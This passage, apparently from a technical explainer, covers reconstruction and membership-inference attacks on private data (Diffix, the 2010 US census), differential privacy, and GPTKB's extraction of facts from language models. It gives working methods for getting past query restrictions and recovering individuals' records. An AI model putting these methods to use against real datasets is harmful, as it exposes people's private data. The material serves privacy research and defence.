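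SQL has no simple test for a digit, so Cohen and Nissim wrote it as an equation. One side multiplies the number by 100 and rounds it down, and the other adds a half to the product before rounding down. The two sides are equal only if the third decimal digit is below 5. This let a single condition select a random-looking group. Two more conditions restricted the query to a range of client numbers and to loans with status C. By combining 25 primes, 14 powers, five digit positions and two versions of the digit test, they obtained 3,500 queries.

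Diffix answered the queries with noise that had a standard deviation of 4. Cohen and Nissim put the answers into the linear program of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, which minimises the sum of the mismatches. They did this for four groups of 73, 110, 130 and 142 clients, with 3,500 queries for each group. They looked for status C in the first three groups and status A in the last. The program classified all 455 clients correctly.

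Cohen and Nissim's first analysis had been less accurate. It required every mismatch to be at most 20, five times the standard deviation of the noise. It recovered the first two groups perfectly, but accuracy was 95% for the third and 75% for the fourth, and adding queries made the fourth worse. These errors occurred because the calculations for large client numbers needed more decimal places than Diffix seemed to support. When they dropped the queries with the highest powers, the remaining 2,000 were enough to recover all 142 statuses correctly. With a smaller selection of 1,000, they recovered all but one.

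Removing the limit of 20 on the error also solved the problem, even with all 3,500 answers. The limit had probably forced the program to fit answers that were simply wrong, so an overseer who suspects such answers should not assume a maximum error.

Cohen and Nissim also tested whether they needed to know the client numbers in advance. They simulated 3,500 Diffix answers about a range of 100 possible numbers, of which 12 belonged to clients. The linear program found 11 of the 12 and included none of the other 88.

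### How noise, queries and table size affect accuracy

The attack showed that 3,500 queries were enough, but not how many were necessary. To find out, Cohen and Nissim simulated a database that added normally distributed noise to its counts, and averaged the results of ten runs for each setting. For a table of 100 records, accuracy crossed 95% and 99% at these points:

| What they varied | What they kept fixed | 99% accuracy | 95% accuracy |
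|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, in steps of 1 | 2,550 queries | lost at a standard deviation of 5 | lost at 7 |
| Queries, in steps of 100 | standard deviation of 4 | passed at 2,050 queries | passed at 1,150 |

The size of the table made little difference. This fits the earlier approximation for random errors, 2σ/√(k − n), where the number of records, n, matters only because it is subtracted from the number of queries, k. For noise of 4 and 100 records, the formula gives about 1,500 queries for 99% accuracy, fewer than the 2,050 in the simulation. The formula assumes least squares, which needs fewer queries than minimizing a sum of mismatches when the noise is normally distributed.

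The simulation suggests that 99% accuracy requires roughly one query per record, plus about 120 times the square of the noise. With 100 records, noise of 2 would require about 600 queries, noise of 4 about 2,000, and noise of 8 about 7,800. The number of queries needed to overcome the noise does not grow with the table, so larger tables need fewer queries per record. For all 827 loans, the rule gives about 2,750 queries, or roughly three per loan, compared with 20 per record in a table of 100. This assumes that the groups are still random enough and that the noise stays at 4.

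By this rule, the four groups in the real attack needed only about 2,000 to 2,100 queries each. Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that they used many more than the noise seemed to require. But 99% accuracy still means one or two errors among 142 clients, and some of the extra queries may have helped correct those. Computing time was no obstacle, since a laptop solved every linear program in the simulations in under four seconds.

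They also simulated Dinur and Nissim's original linear program, which requires a maximum error. Accuracy fell when the maximum was too high, and the program often had no solution when it was too low. For example, with a maximum of 2.5 standard deviations and noise of 4, half of the runs with 1,850 queries failed.

Diffix's rules did make reconstruction harder. Each additional condition added noise, which raised the number of queries needed. The rules also forced Cohen and Nissim to experiment until they found a formula that Diffix would accept, from which they could then generate thousands of queries. The search for a formula is easy to overlook when estimating a query budget because it does not depend on the number of records.

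### Two repairs and a second attack

Aircloak responded by restricting the questions further. According to the *Specification for Diffix Cedar*, the next version labelled a column "isolating" if at least 80% of its values each belonged to only one person. Users could no longer do arithmetic on such columns, which ruled out the trick with client numbers.

In the summer of 2020, during a second bounty programme, Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman found another source of random digits in a table of taxi rides. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) describes their attack. The pickup latitude column did not count as isolating, partly because many rows contained a zero. But by selecting rides of three particular distances, the three researchers got about 450 rides that all had different latitudes. The last four decimal places of a latitude are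 practically random, so the same digit test worked and recovered, with over 95% accuracy, whether each passenger had paid by card or in cash.

The method also worked for values longer than a single bit. The researchers asked for sums instead of counts and recovered the exact number of passengers for more than 75% of the rides. They recovered social security numbers one digit at a time and got about 90% of the full numbers right.

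Aircloak then prohibited arithmetic inside rounding functions, which the digit test depends on. Francis (2021), in *Specification of Diffix Dogwood*, lists this rule and the one about isolating columns as the defence against linear-program reconstruction. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* warns that the new rule does not exclude other ways of getting random groups from the data.

Diffix Elm, which followed in 2022, removed most of the query language. It offers only counts, and users can group records but cannot write conditions. Francis and colleagues explain that earlier versions were never widely used, partly because the restrictions and missing data made them hard to work with.

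Elm has one mode for trusted users and one for untrusted users. The modes add the same noise and differ only in which questions they permit, so the designers' tests show what the restrictions contribute. In both modes, the attacker knows everybody's identification code, a string of random characters, and groups people by parts of it. Trusted users can choose any part of the code, while untrusted users have to start from the first character.

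Francis and colleagues scored attacks on a scale from 0 (no better than a statistical guess) to 1 (complete certainty). In the untrusted mode, the score never exceeded 0.2, even when the attacker already knew half of the hidden values. In the trusted mode, some attacks were very effective. With 200 people, eight possible symbols per character and the weakest privacy setting, the score reached 0.5 once the codes were about 30 characters long.

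An untrusted user quickly runs out of useful questions. With eight possible symbols, the first character divides 100 people into groups of about 12. The first two characters divide them into groups of one or two, which Elm suppresses. Since the same question always gets the same noise, an overseer with only these groupings would gain nothing from more queries.

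## The US census: published tables reconstructed, then protected with noise

Cohen and Nissim could design thousands of queries for their attack on Diffix. Census users can't choose their queries, because the statistical agency decides which tables to publish. After counting 308.7 million people in 2010, the US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) tested whether individual records could be recovered from those statistics.

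The Bureau had considered tables much safer to publish than individual records. It released records for only a 10% sample, and gave each person's location only to within an area of at least 100,000 people. Its tables covered areas as small as a census block, which had 50 residents on average and sometimes only one. Before making the tables, the Bureau swapped some households with similar ones elsewhere. Otherwise it relied on the totals to hide individuals.

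### From tables back to people

Abowd and colleagues used 34 tables on sex, age, race and ethnicity. For inhabited areas, these tables contain 5.0 billion counts, about 16 per person, excluding counts that can be calculated from others. Each count is a sum over the unknown records, so it gives one equation. For each area, a commercial solver searched for a set of whole-number records that satisfied all the equations, and the team kept the first set the solver found.

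One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The table of sex by age lists one man aged 67 to 69. A table that covers only White, non-Hispanic residents also lists one man aged 67 to 69, so he must be White and non-Hispanic. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for this block.

The block tables sort ages into 38 groups, with single years up to 21 and mostly five-year bands after that. Two of the tables together give the exact number of males and females in each group, so the reconstruction can be wrong only about race, ethnicity and the exact age within a group. Tables for census tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks, give single years of age but don't show who lives in which block.

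The team compared the reconstructed records with the confidential answers people had originally given. With ages in groups, 91.9% of the records matched on every variable, compared with 46.6% with exact ages. A perfect reconstruction would have matched only 96.4% with grouped ages, because the Bureau had made the tables from the swapped records.

An outsider cannot check a reconstruction against the confidential answers. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each with different consequences for reidentification. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating that, with ages in groups, no other solution can differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of the records. Both claims can be true. For example, if 1,000 blocks each leave one yes/no detail open,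 there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ solutions, but any two of them agree on nearly everybody.

In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fits the published tables. With 32 tables instead of 34, the figure falls to 83 million people. An attacker can identify these blocks from the tables alone and so knows that the reconstructed records are right, but only as matches to the swapped data. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 74% of the records in the swapped data matched the original answers.

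The privacy researcher Desfontaines describes an easier check, which is to run a reconstruction many times with different random choices and rank the records by how often they recur. An overseer who has no true entries to compare with could use this check.

### How much guessing achieves

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many of the matches would have happened by chance. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, in national proportions. They then drew new random combinations of age and sex and found a match in the blocks 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block is correct for 77.8% of people. Together, these two guesses should match on age, sex, race and ethnicity about 40.9% of the time. An early version of the Bureau's experiment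 had achieved a match rate of 46.48% with exact ages.

They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks than in small ones. Reconstruction should work best in small blocks, but a random guess is more likely to match somebody in a large one.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the comparison overcounts matches because several guesses can match the same resident. Their own procedure removes each resident after one match. Their main reply is that a guess can match a resident without revealing anything about her census answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone in the 2020 census. Anybody can guess that a particular resident is White, and the guess is just as good if she never returned her form. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* makes a similar point, calling guesses of a block's majority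 race a "non-attack" because census data are supposed to allow such inferences.

A record is exposed only if the attacker does better than would have been possible without it. To measure this, the team imagined an attacker who has a list of people with their addresses, sex and age, and wants to add their race and ethnicity. The attacker can look up each person in the reconstructed records or guess from the block's make-up. The table shows how often each method was right when the list was accurate. Each "unusual resident" lived in a block with only one solution, was the only person there of their sex and age group, and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity.

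| Source of race and ethnicity | All residents | Unusual residents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed records | 77.9% | 95.2% |
| Most common combination in the block | 76.6% | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's make-up | 66.3% | 20.2% |

Over the whole population, the reconstruction beat the better of the two guesses by about one percentage point, so Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the overall match rate is poor evidence of a threat. For the 3.4 million unusual residents, about 1% of the population, the better guess was the random one, and the reconstruction beat it by 75 points. The attacker found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million of those.

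Ruggles later argued that an investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. The data are mostly wrong about exact ages, but the attack on the unusual residents needs only age groups. Ruggles and Van Riper also consider the census questions harmless, because voter registers and property records often contain the same information. If they are right, a reconstruction would do less harm, but it would still recover just as much data.

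An overseer testing a model has to make the same comparison. If 10% of the documents on a list were in a training set, answering "no" every time gets 90% right, so a method that gets 92% right has recovered very little. The overseer should subtract what they could have guessed without asking, and do so separately for the records that guessing gets wrong, because an average over the whole list can hide complete success on a small group.

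### Noise in the 2020 tables

For the 2020 census, the Bureau replaced swapping with random noise designed to satisfy differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues ran the new system on the 2010 records and repeated their attack. The share of reconstructed records that matched the original answers, with ages in groups, fell from 91.9% to 36.6%. For the unusual residents, the attacker's accuracy fell from 95% to 22%, about the same as guessing at random in proportion to the block's make-up. Swapping half of all households would have left that accuracy at 78%.

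The noise also makes the published figures less accurate for legitimate users, which is why Ruggles and Van Riper wanted a rigorous test of the threat first. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned "noise infusion" in the Bureau's statistics. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* reproduces the order, which tells the Bureau to use coarser categories and to withhold figures only as a last resort. With either method, the Bureau protects people by answering fewer questions. *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (Wang, 2026) reported that the public might get less data for redrawing electoral districts and other uses. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, officials have since conceded that the ban will prevent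 the Bureau from publishing some data.

### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single record. Let M be a method that uses chance to turn a dataset into an output, such as a set of noisy tables. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

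Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which one record can raise the probability of any output. That factor is at most 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and 2.72 when ε = 1. The number δ (delta) allows for a small chance that this limit fails. Bach notes that how small δ should be is partly a policy decision, but a common requirement is that it be less than 1/n for n records.

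If δ is 0, the definition also limits what anybody can infer, whatever else they know. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain document is in the dataset. After seeing the output, the overseer can be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) sure that it is. This is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10, so the guarantee is weak when ε is large.

A single count needs very little noise. One record changes the count by at most one, and the standard choice is Laplace noise, whose probability density at x is

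(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|).

This density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit away from zero. Changing the true count by one therefore changes the probability of any answer by at most that factor, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2/ε, or about 1.4 for ε = 1, regardless of how many records the table has.

The noise must have no upper limit if δ is 0. Suppose it could never exceed 10, and a count is 60 with Ann's record and 59 without it. An answer of 70 would then prove that the dataset contains her record.

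### Ten thousand counts about ten thousand records

Privacy losses add up across questions. To keep the total loss at ε, an answerer can divide ε equally among k counts, which multiplies the Laplace noise in each by k. For 10,000 counts and ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14,000, which would make the answers useless for a table of only 10,000 records.

Allowing a small δ reduces the noise considerably. One record can change each of the k counts by at most one. If we treat the counts as the coordinates of a point, the record moves that point by at most √k. With two counts, this distance is √2, the diagonal of a square with sides of one. Bell-curve noise spreads the point equally in all directions, so the noise only has to mask a movement of that length. The noise in each count therefore grows as √k/ε.

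For k = 10,000 and ε = 1, this comes to 100. For a table of 10,000 records, this is also √n, the size of error at which reconstruction starts to fail. The formula leaves out a factor that depends on δ. If δ is one in a million, the factor is about 4.2, so the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 420.

Asking more questions doesn't help. By the earlier approximation for random errors, k counts with noise σ leave an error of 2σ/√(k − n) in each recovered bit before rounding. If σ is √k/ε, this error never falls below 2/ε, because σ grows as fast as averaging reduces the error. For ε = 1, the overseer gets at most 60% of the bits right, or 52% when we include the factor of 4.2.

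Dwork, Smith and colleagues point out in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* that the noise needed for differential privacy matches the limits set by known attacks. Answering as many queries with much less noise would allow one of those attacks, so meeting the strict definition reduces accuracy little more than blocking the attacks does.

The overseer can still learn about groups. Noise of 100 changes an average over all 10,000 records by one percentage point, and noise of 420 changes it by about four. Asking fewer questions makes the answers more accurate. With only 100 questions, the noise falls to about 42, which is less than one percentage point even for a group of 5,000.

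For very long lists of questions, other methods are more accurate than adding separate noise to each count. Bun and colleagues describe one by Hardt and Rothblum whose error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of questions. Going from a thousand questions to a million raises the error by about 40%, although the error also grows with the number of attributes per record. An overseer could get useful answers about a great many groups without being able to recover the individual records.

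### Answering from half of the records

Preventing reconstruction is easier than providing differential privacy. The answerer described earlier computes every total from a random half of the records and doubles it, which is enough to prevent full reconstruction. For 10,000 random bits, a total over a random subset is typically off by less than 50.

Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan (2025), in *Intro to Membership Inference Attacks*, give a formula for how much an attacker can recover. Suppose the answerer uses k of the n records and a share p of all the bits are 1. The attacker gets the k bits right and guesses the more common value for the rest, so the expected share of correct bits is

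k/n + (1 − k/n) × max(p, 1 − p).

If half of the records are used and half of the bits are 1, the accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% from guessing alone. If only 10% of the bits are 1, the accuracy is 95%, compared with 90% from guessing alone.

Honaker and colleagues ask their students whether this defence is satisfactory. It isn't, because the 5,000 people in the chosen half have no protection. The attacker can divide the published totals by two to get exact totals for that half. By also asking how many records fit each description, regardless of their secret bit, the attacker can find out who is in it. Each person in the dataset therefore has a 50% chance of being completely exposed, which could not happen if their record were missing. The method can satisfy differential privacy only if δ is at least ½.

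Using a smaller sample exposes fewer people but doesn't better protect those in it. If the answerer uses 100 of the 10,000 records, the attacker can expect to get only 50.5% of the bits right, but still learns every bit for the 100 people sampled. Domingo-Ferrer views sampling more favourably, because somebody whose details match a record can say that it belongs to another person with the same details. This defence works only if such people exist, whereas the reconstruction theorems assume that the known attributes single out each record.

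### Detecting a record through heavy noise

Noise larger than √n stops an attacker from recovering unknown bits, but someone who already has a complete record may still be able to tell whether the dataset contains it. Fingerprinting attacks do this with records that have very many attributes. The name comes from the codes that publishers hide in copies of digital content to trace leaks.

Suppose each record has d yes/no attributes, each set by a fair coin toss, and the answerer gives a noisy count of the yeses for each attribute. Every record shifts each count slightly towards its own value. To test a candidate record, the attacker measures how far each count is from half the number of records, adding that distance to a score if it is in the direction of the candidate's value and subtracting it if not. A record from outside the dataset scores zero on average, while one from inside gains a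 little on average from each attribute. That total gain grows in proportion to d, while the random variation in the score grows only as √d.

With 10,000 records, exact counts and about 90,000 attributes, the average member scores three standard deviations above the average outsider. If the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 500, five times √n, the same separation takes about nine million attributes. DNA has enough attributes to make such tests practical. Dwork and colleagues recount that in 2008 researchers showed they could tell whether a given person's DNA was in a medical study from published frequencies of genetic variants. The US National Institutes of Health then restricted access to such statistics.

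Bun and colleagues proved a much stronger result, in which the errors need not be random. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about n² counts are enough to identify a member of a dataset of n records, even if every count is off by up to a third of n. For 10,000 records, that is about 100 million counts. They also showed how to build attacks that still work when a small share of the answers are completely wrong.

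Differential privacy prevents these attacks too, because it requires more noise as the number of attributes, d, grows. If the noise in each count is √d/ε, members score only about ε/2 standard deviations higher than outsiders, however large d is. For ε = 1 this is about half a standard deviation, too little to identify anybody reliably.

An attacker can sometimes detect that a record is in the data without being able to recover it. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Each record is a row of random bits, and the answerer groups the bits into pairs and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. An attacker with a candidate row of 100 bits can compare its 50 pairs with the published rows. With 10,000 published rows, the chance of a false match is about one in 100 billion. But an attacker without a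 candidate learns nothing about any single bit, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore classify fingerprinting as membership inference. They prove that some methods can prevent records from being extracted in the same case that Bun and colleagues used to show that differential privacy was impossible. So an overseer with copies of suspected documents may be able to tell whether they were in the data, even when it cannot discover unknown documents.

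### Noise in the answers and noise in the training

A private database has to look at its records again for every new question, so it must track how much of its privacy budget, ε, it has used. Bach describes two usual solutions when the number of questions is unknown. The database can limit the number of questions or use half of the remaining ε on each one. With the second method and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 for the first question and doubles with each later one, exceeding 10,000 by the thirteenth.

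A developer can instead add the noise while training a model. The usual method limits how much each training example can affect each parameter update and adds random noise to the update. The finished model, treated as a single output, then satisfies differential privacy. Every later answer depends on the training data only through the model, so if including a record makes no model more than e^ε times as likely, it also makes no set of answers more than e^ε times as likely.

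The guarantee then holds however many queries the overseer makes, even with white-box access to every parameter. If ε = 1, δ = 0 and the overseer starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data, they can never become more than 73% sure.

Mukherjee and Lokam (2023), in *On the Query Complexity of Training Data Reconstruction in Private Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of queries needed to recover a training record, but their "query" means something different. The attacker, who knows every other record, receives a new model for each query, and the developer trains every one of these models on the same data with fresh noise. When δ is 0, the number of models needed to recover the missing record to within a distance β is at least proportional to

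ln(R²/β²) / ln((e^ε + 1)/2),

where R is the largest possible distance between two records. For a precision of 1% of R, this gives about 15 models if ε is 1 and about 180 if ε is 0.1, leaving out a constant factor. Somebody questioning one finished model has made one such query, however many questions they ask. A developer who repeatedly retrains on the same data and releases each version weakens the protection.

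In practice the guarantee is often loose. Mukherjee and Lokam report that most deployments treat values of ε between 2 and 4 as private enough. At ε = 2 the overseer can be at most 88% certain, and at ε = 4 at most 98%. A smaller ε makes the model worse at its task. Domingo-Ferrer writes that meaningful privacy settings can reduce a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more, and considers this a large sacrifice to stop attacks that he thinks rarely work in real conditions.

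The limit also applies to one record at a time. If 100 training documents contain the same fact, removing all of them can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(100ε), which is effectively no restriction when ε = 1. A privately trained model can therefore still learn widely repeated facts and general patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer, and an overseer can still find them by asking.

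## GPTKB: writing out the facts a language model holds

An overseer who writes all the questions in advance will only find what they thought to ask about. GPTKB, a project based at TU Dresden, avoids this by drawing each new question from the model's earlier answers. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, used it to collect 101 million statements from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

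### One question per entity

GPTKB stores facts as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Nelson Mandela, award, Nobel Peace Prize). It collects them in a loop:

1. Choose a first subject, the seed. Hu and colleagues chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who wrote about linking documents in 1945.
2. Ask the model for everything it knows about the seed, as a list of triples. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. It asks for an empty list if the model does not know the subject.
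3. Pick out the named entities among the objects, such as people, places, organisations and works of art. The model does this sorting too. MIT is an entity, but a date is not.
4. Ask the same question about every new entity, and go back to step 3.

Starting from Bush, the loop reaches MIT in one round, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues then merged some duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf".

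GPTKB builds its list of entities from the model's answers, unlike the attacks on databases, which needed a list of records to start. However, each question is about a single entity, so the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of entities.

The project has since repeated the process with two larger OpenAI models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) used GPT-5.1 to build GPTKB 2.0, which was released in August 2026.

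| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 (GPTKB 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost | about $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True triples (automatic check of 1,000) | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

The first GPTKB run queried GPT-4o-mini about 5.8 million entities and got an empty list for half of them. GPTKB 2.0 took 47.7 million calls, but only about a million of these were queries for facts. The others sorted and merged the answers, mostly with the cheaper GPT-5-mini. An overseer with a tight query budget could leave that work to a different model and plan for only the million fact queries. Those queries cost about $4,200 in total, or 0.4 cents each, and each returned 38 triples on average.

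None of the three runs finished. The first two stopped after ten rounds. About 600,000 of the 1.6 million entities in GPTKB 2.0 came up in an answer but were never the subject of a question.

### Names and accuracy

The first two runs identified each entity by its name alone, so they merged Munich the city with *Munich* the film and wasted queries asking about the same thing under several names. In GPTKB 2.0, every entity also has a number and a one-sentence description. When a name comes up, a model compares it with the most similar entities found so far to determine whether it refers to one of them. The question about each entity then includes its description, to specify which Munich is meant.

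This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities. The United States had 128 names, and 309 different entities were called "Faculty of Law". In manual checks of 100 cases each, 98% of merges between identical names and 91% of merges between different names were correct. Merging is slow because each decision can depend on earlier ones, so the program cannot make them all at once.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that one person checked 200 of the knowledge base's triples and rated 94.5% true and 2% false. A second person checked half of them, rated 90% true, and agreed with the first on 90 of the 100. In the automatic check, a model that could search the web rated 92.8% of triples true when it saw the subject's description, but only 80% without it. Some triples are hard to understand on their own, which explains part of the drop. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions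 itself, so they may also have made its mistakes look more convincing.

The checks account for part of the improvement from 31% to 92.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, the checking model was given only five search results for a fixed query, and it rated another 61% of the triples as plausible and only 7% as false. Some of the entities were invented, such as a series of fictional agents that differed only in their numbers.

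An overseer may want to know about a model's false beliefs as well as its true ones. The accuracy figures do not separate an error the model repeats every time from one it made up for a single answer. Repeating the questions would help to tell them apart, but would multiply the number of queries.

The loop's main advantage is that it finds entities an overseer might not think to ask about. Hu and colleagues looked up 1,000 entities from GPTKB 2.0 in Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain, and 36.8% were missing. An overseer who took the list of subjects from Wikidata would not have asked about these. In a separate check of such missing entities, web searches confirmed that 90.5% exist.

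### Whether the questions run out

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested whether the loop ever ends. They restricted it to three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten runs on each topic ended on their own, in about three hours or less. The runs averaged 1,670 entities for Babylon, 163 for the sitcom and 274 for the share index. Ten more Babylon runs with different seeds also ended, as did ten with a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Both sets produced about as many entities as the original Babylon runs.

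The language affected whether a Babylon run finished and how many entities it found. The runs in English, Russian, Spanish, Turkish, Swedish, Arabic and Polish finished, but the ones in Italian, German and French were still going after 96 hours, when Giordano and Razniewski stopped them. By then the Italian run had found 11,759 entities, while the Turkish run had finished with 412.

They also ran the Babylon test twice on each of five open models. Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b finished in about an hour, with averages of 737 and 960 entities, respectively. Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken 7B did not finish within 96 hours.

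The endless runs mostly produced junk. The Italian run kept producing slightly different names for the same things, such as the government of Elam and "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout reached 440,000 entities, among them made-up Wikidata codes and the central bank of Iraq, which dates from 1947. Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to one name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. An overseer therefore cannot take a growing list as a sign that the model holds facts not yet listed.

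The set-up also affects whether a run ends. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) presents a public tool for such runs that merges names in the same way as GPTKB 2.0. With Llama 3.3 70B, runs about Babylon in German and Italian ended within three hours, and they also ended without the merging. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in an hour in the earlier test, hit a six-hour limit. The largest run that ended was about Germany. It used the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and took 6.3 days to find 29,423 entities and 223,237 triples.

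Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a topic should be complete about 20 rounds after the loop first reaches it, because Babylon took about that long. The runs on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 stopped after ten rounds, so by this rule they probably did not complete any topic as broad as Babylon.

Repeated runs found about the same number of entities, but often different ones. Counting only exact matches, 33% of the names found in either of two runs on Babylon were found in both, compared with 41% for the sitcom and 51% for the share index. If both runs list the same number of names, an overlap of 33% means that about half of each list is missing from the other. These runs used a temperature of 0, which should make the output as repeatable as possible.

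Some mismatches are only differences in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". When Giordano and Razniewski also accepted names with nearly the same meaning, 58% of the names in one Babylon run had a counterpart in the other. Other entities were really missing, usually because the run had not reached an earlier entity that would have led to them. For example, one run never reached Tushratta, a king from the 14th century BC, because the entity whose facts mention him had not come up. Well-known entities recurred more reliably than obscure ones.

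Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only the entities that several runs share. Three Babylon runs had between 564 and 689 entities in common, and these shared lists resembled each other more closely than single runs did. But an overseer looking for something rare should instead pool the runs, because rare entities are the most likely to appear in only one.

### Why the result is a lower bound on knowledge

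Hu and colleagues say that their method gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because the answers depend on the prompt and a better prompt may bring out more facts. This bound is a number of facts, unlike the lower bounds on queries in earlier sections.

GPTKB asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times, and the results show how much one question can miss. In 52 of the answers, the model gave about 21 triples each. Together these answers contained 79 different triples, so a single answer had only about a quarter of them, although some of the 79 were rewordings. Another 32 answers were longer, with 38 triples on average.

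The number of triples in an answer also seems to follow the prompt, which gives 10 and 50 as examples. In the full run, 860,000 entities had 10 triples, 66,000 had 50, and most of the others were close to one of these numbers.

Whether a model states a fact can also depend on which entity it is asked about. GPT-4o-mini produced 318,000 triples that name somebody's spouse, but only 8,000 of them have a counterpart that names the same couple in reverse. The model invented some of the spouses. In other cases, it gave the marriage when asked about one partner but not the other, so a run that never asked about the first partner would have missed it.

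A rough comparison with storage capacity supports the same conclusion. Outside estimates put GPT-4o-mini at about 8 billion parameters, or 79 for every triple in the first run. Hu and colleagues calculate from another group's experiments with artificial data that a model may need as few as four parameters per triple. At that rate, the run found only about a twentieth of what the model could hold. But nobody knows whether the rate applies to real data, and a model also has to store grammar, code and much else.

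The raw number of triples includes some the model made up while answering, so it is not a lower bound on the facts the model holds. An overseer should first subtract the made-up triples that a check can identify.

### Good–Turing estimation

An overseer can estimate how much has not come out from how often the answers repeat. Suppose the overseer asks a model 1,000 times to name a theorem, and 150 theorems come up exactly once. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides 150 by 1,000 to estimate that the next answer has about a 15% chance of being a theorem that has not come up before.

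To see why, we can pick one of the 1,000 answers at random and treat it as the last. It would have been new only if its theorem does not appear among the other 999 answers. This is true of the 150 theorems that came up once, so the chance is 150 in 1,000.

The estimate needs independent answers, and it can be well off for small samples. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for N answers: with a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is at most

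1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 1,000 answers and a probability of 95%, this is 16 percentage points, so the true figure in the example could be between 0 and 31%. For 100,000 answers, it is 1.6 points. These are worst cases, and the error is usually much smaller.

The 15% is a share of future answers, so the overseer cannot infer from it how many theorems are missing. Those answers could be spread over a few hundred theorems that each come up once in a few thousand answers, or over millions that each hardly ever come up.

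We can apply the same calculation to GPTKB 2.0. Its triples mention entities 15.8 million times as objects, and 885,000 entities occur only once. If the mentions were independent, about 5.6% of further mentions would name new entities. Each question returns about 16 mentions, so it would add nearly one new entity to the list while removing one. This would explain why the list was still so long after a million questions. The figure is only a rough guide, though, because the mentions are not independent: each answer determines which questions come later.

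An overseer may also want to know how many new items a larger budget would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, retell the best-known example. In the 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. To predict how many new species he would find in another two years, one alternately adds and subtracts these numbers:

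118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75.

In general, let t be the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one, and nₛ the number of items that came up s times. The estimated number of new items is

t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − …

This works well as long as the new sample is no larger than the old one. Beyond that, the powers of t grow so fast that the formula's estimates become unreliable. For four more years of trapping, t is 2, and the formula predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's table, which goes up to 15 catches. Without the table's last column, it predicts minus 188,220.

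Orlitsky and colleagues prove that giving less weight to the later terms lets one look further ahead. The limit for t then grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of answers, and no method can do better for every possible distribution. Even with a million answers, an overseer can therefore look ahead by only a modest multiple of that number. Estimating the total number of items is harder still and requires assuming that no item is rarer than some known limit.

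### How many theorems a model knows

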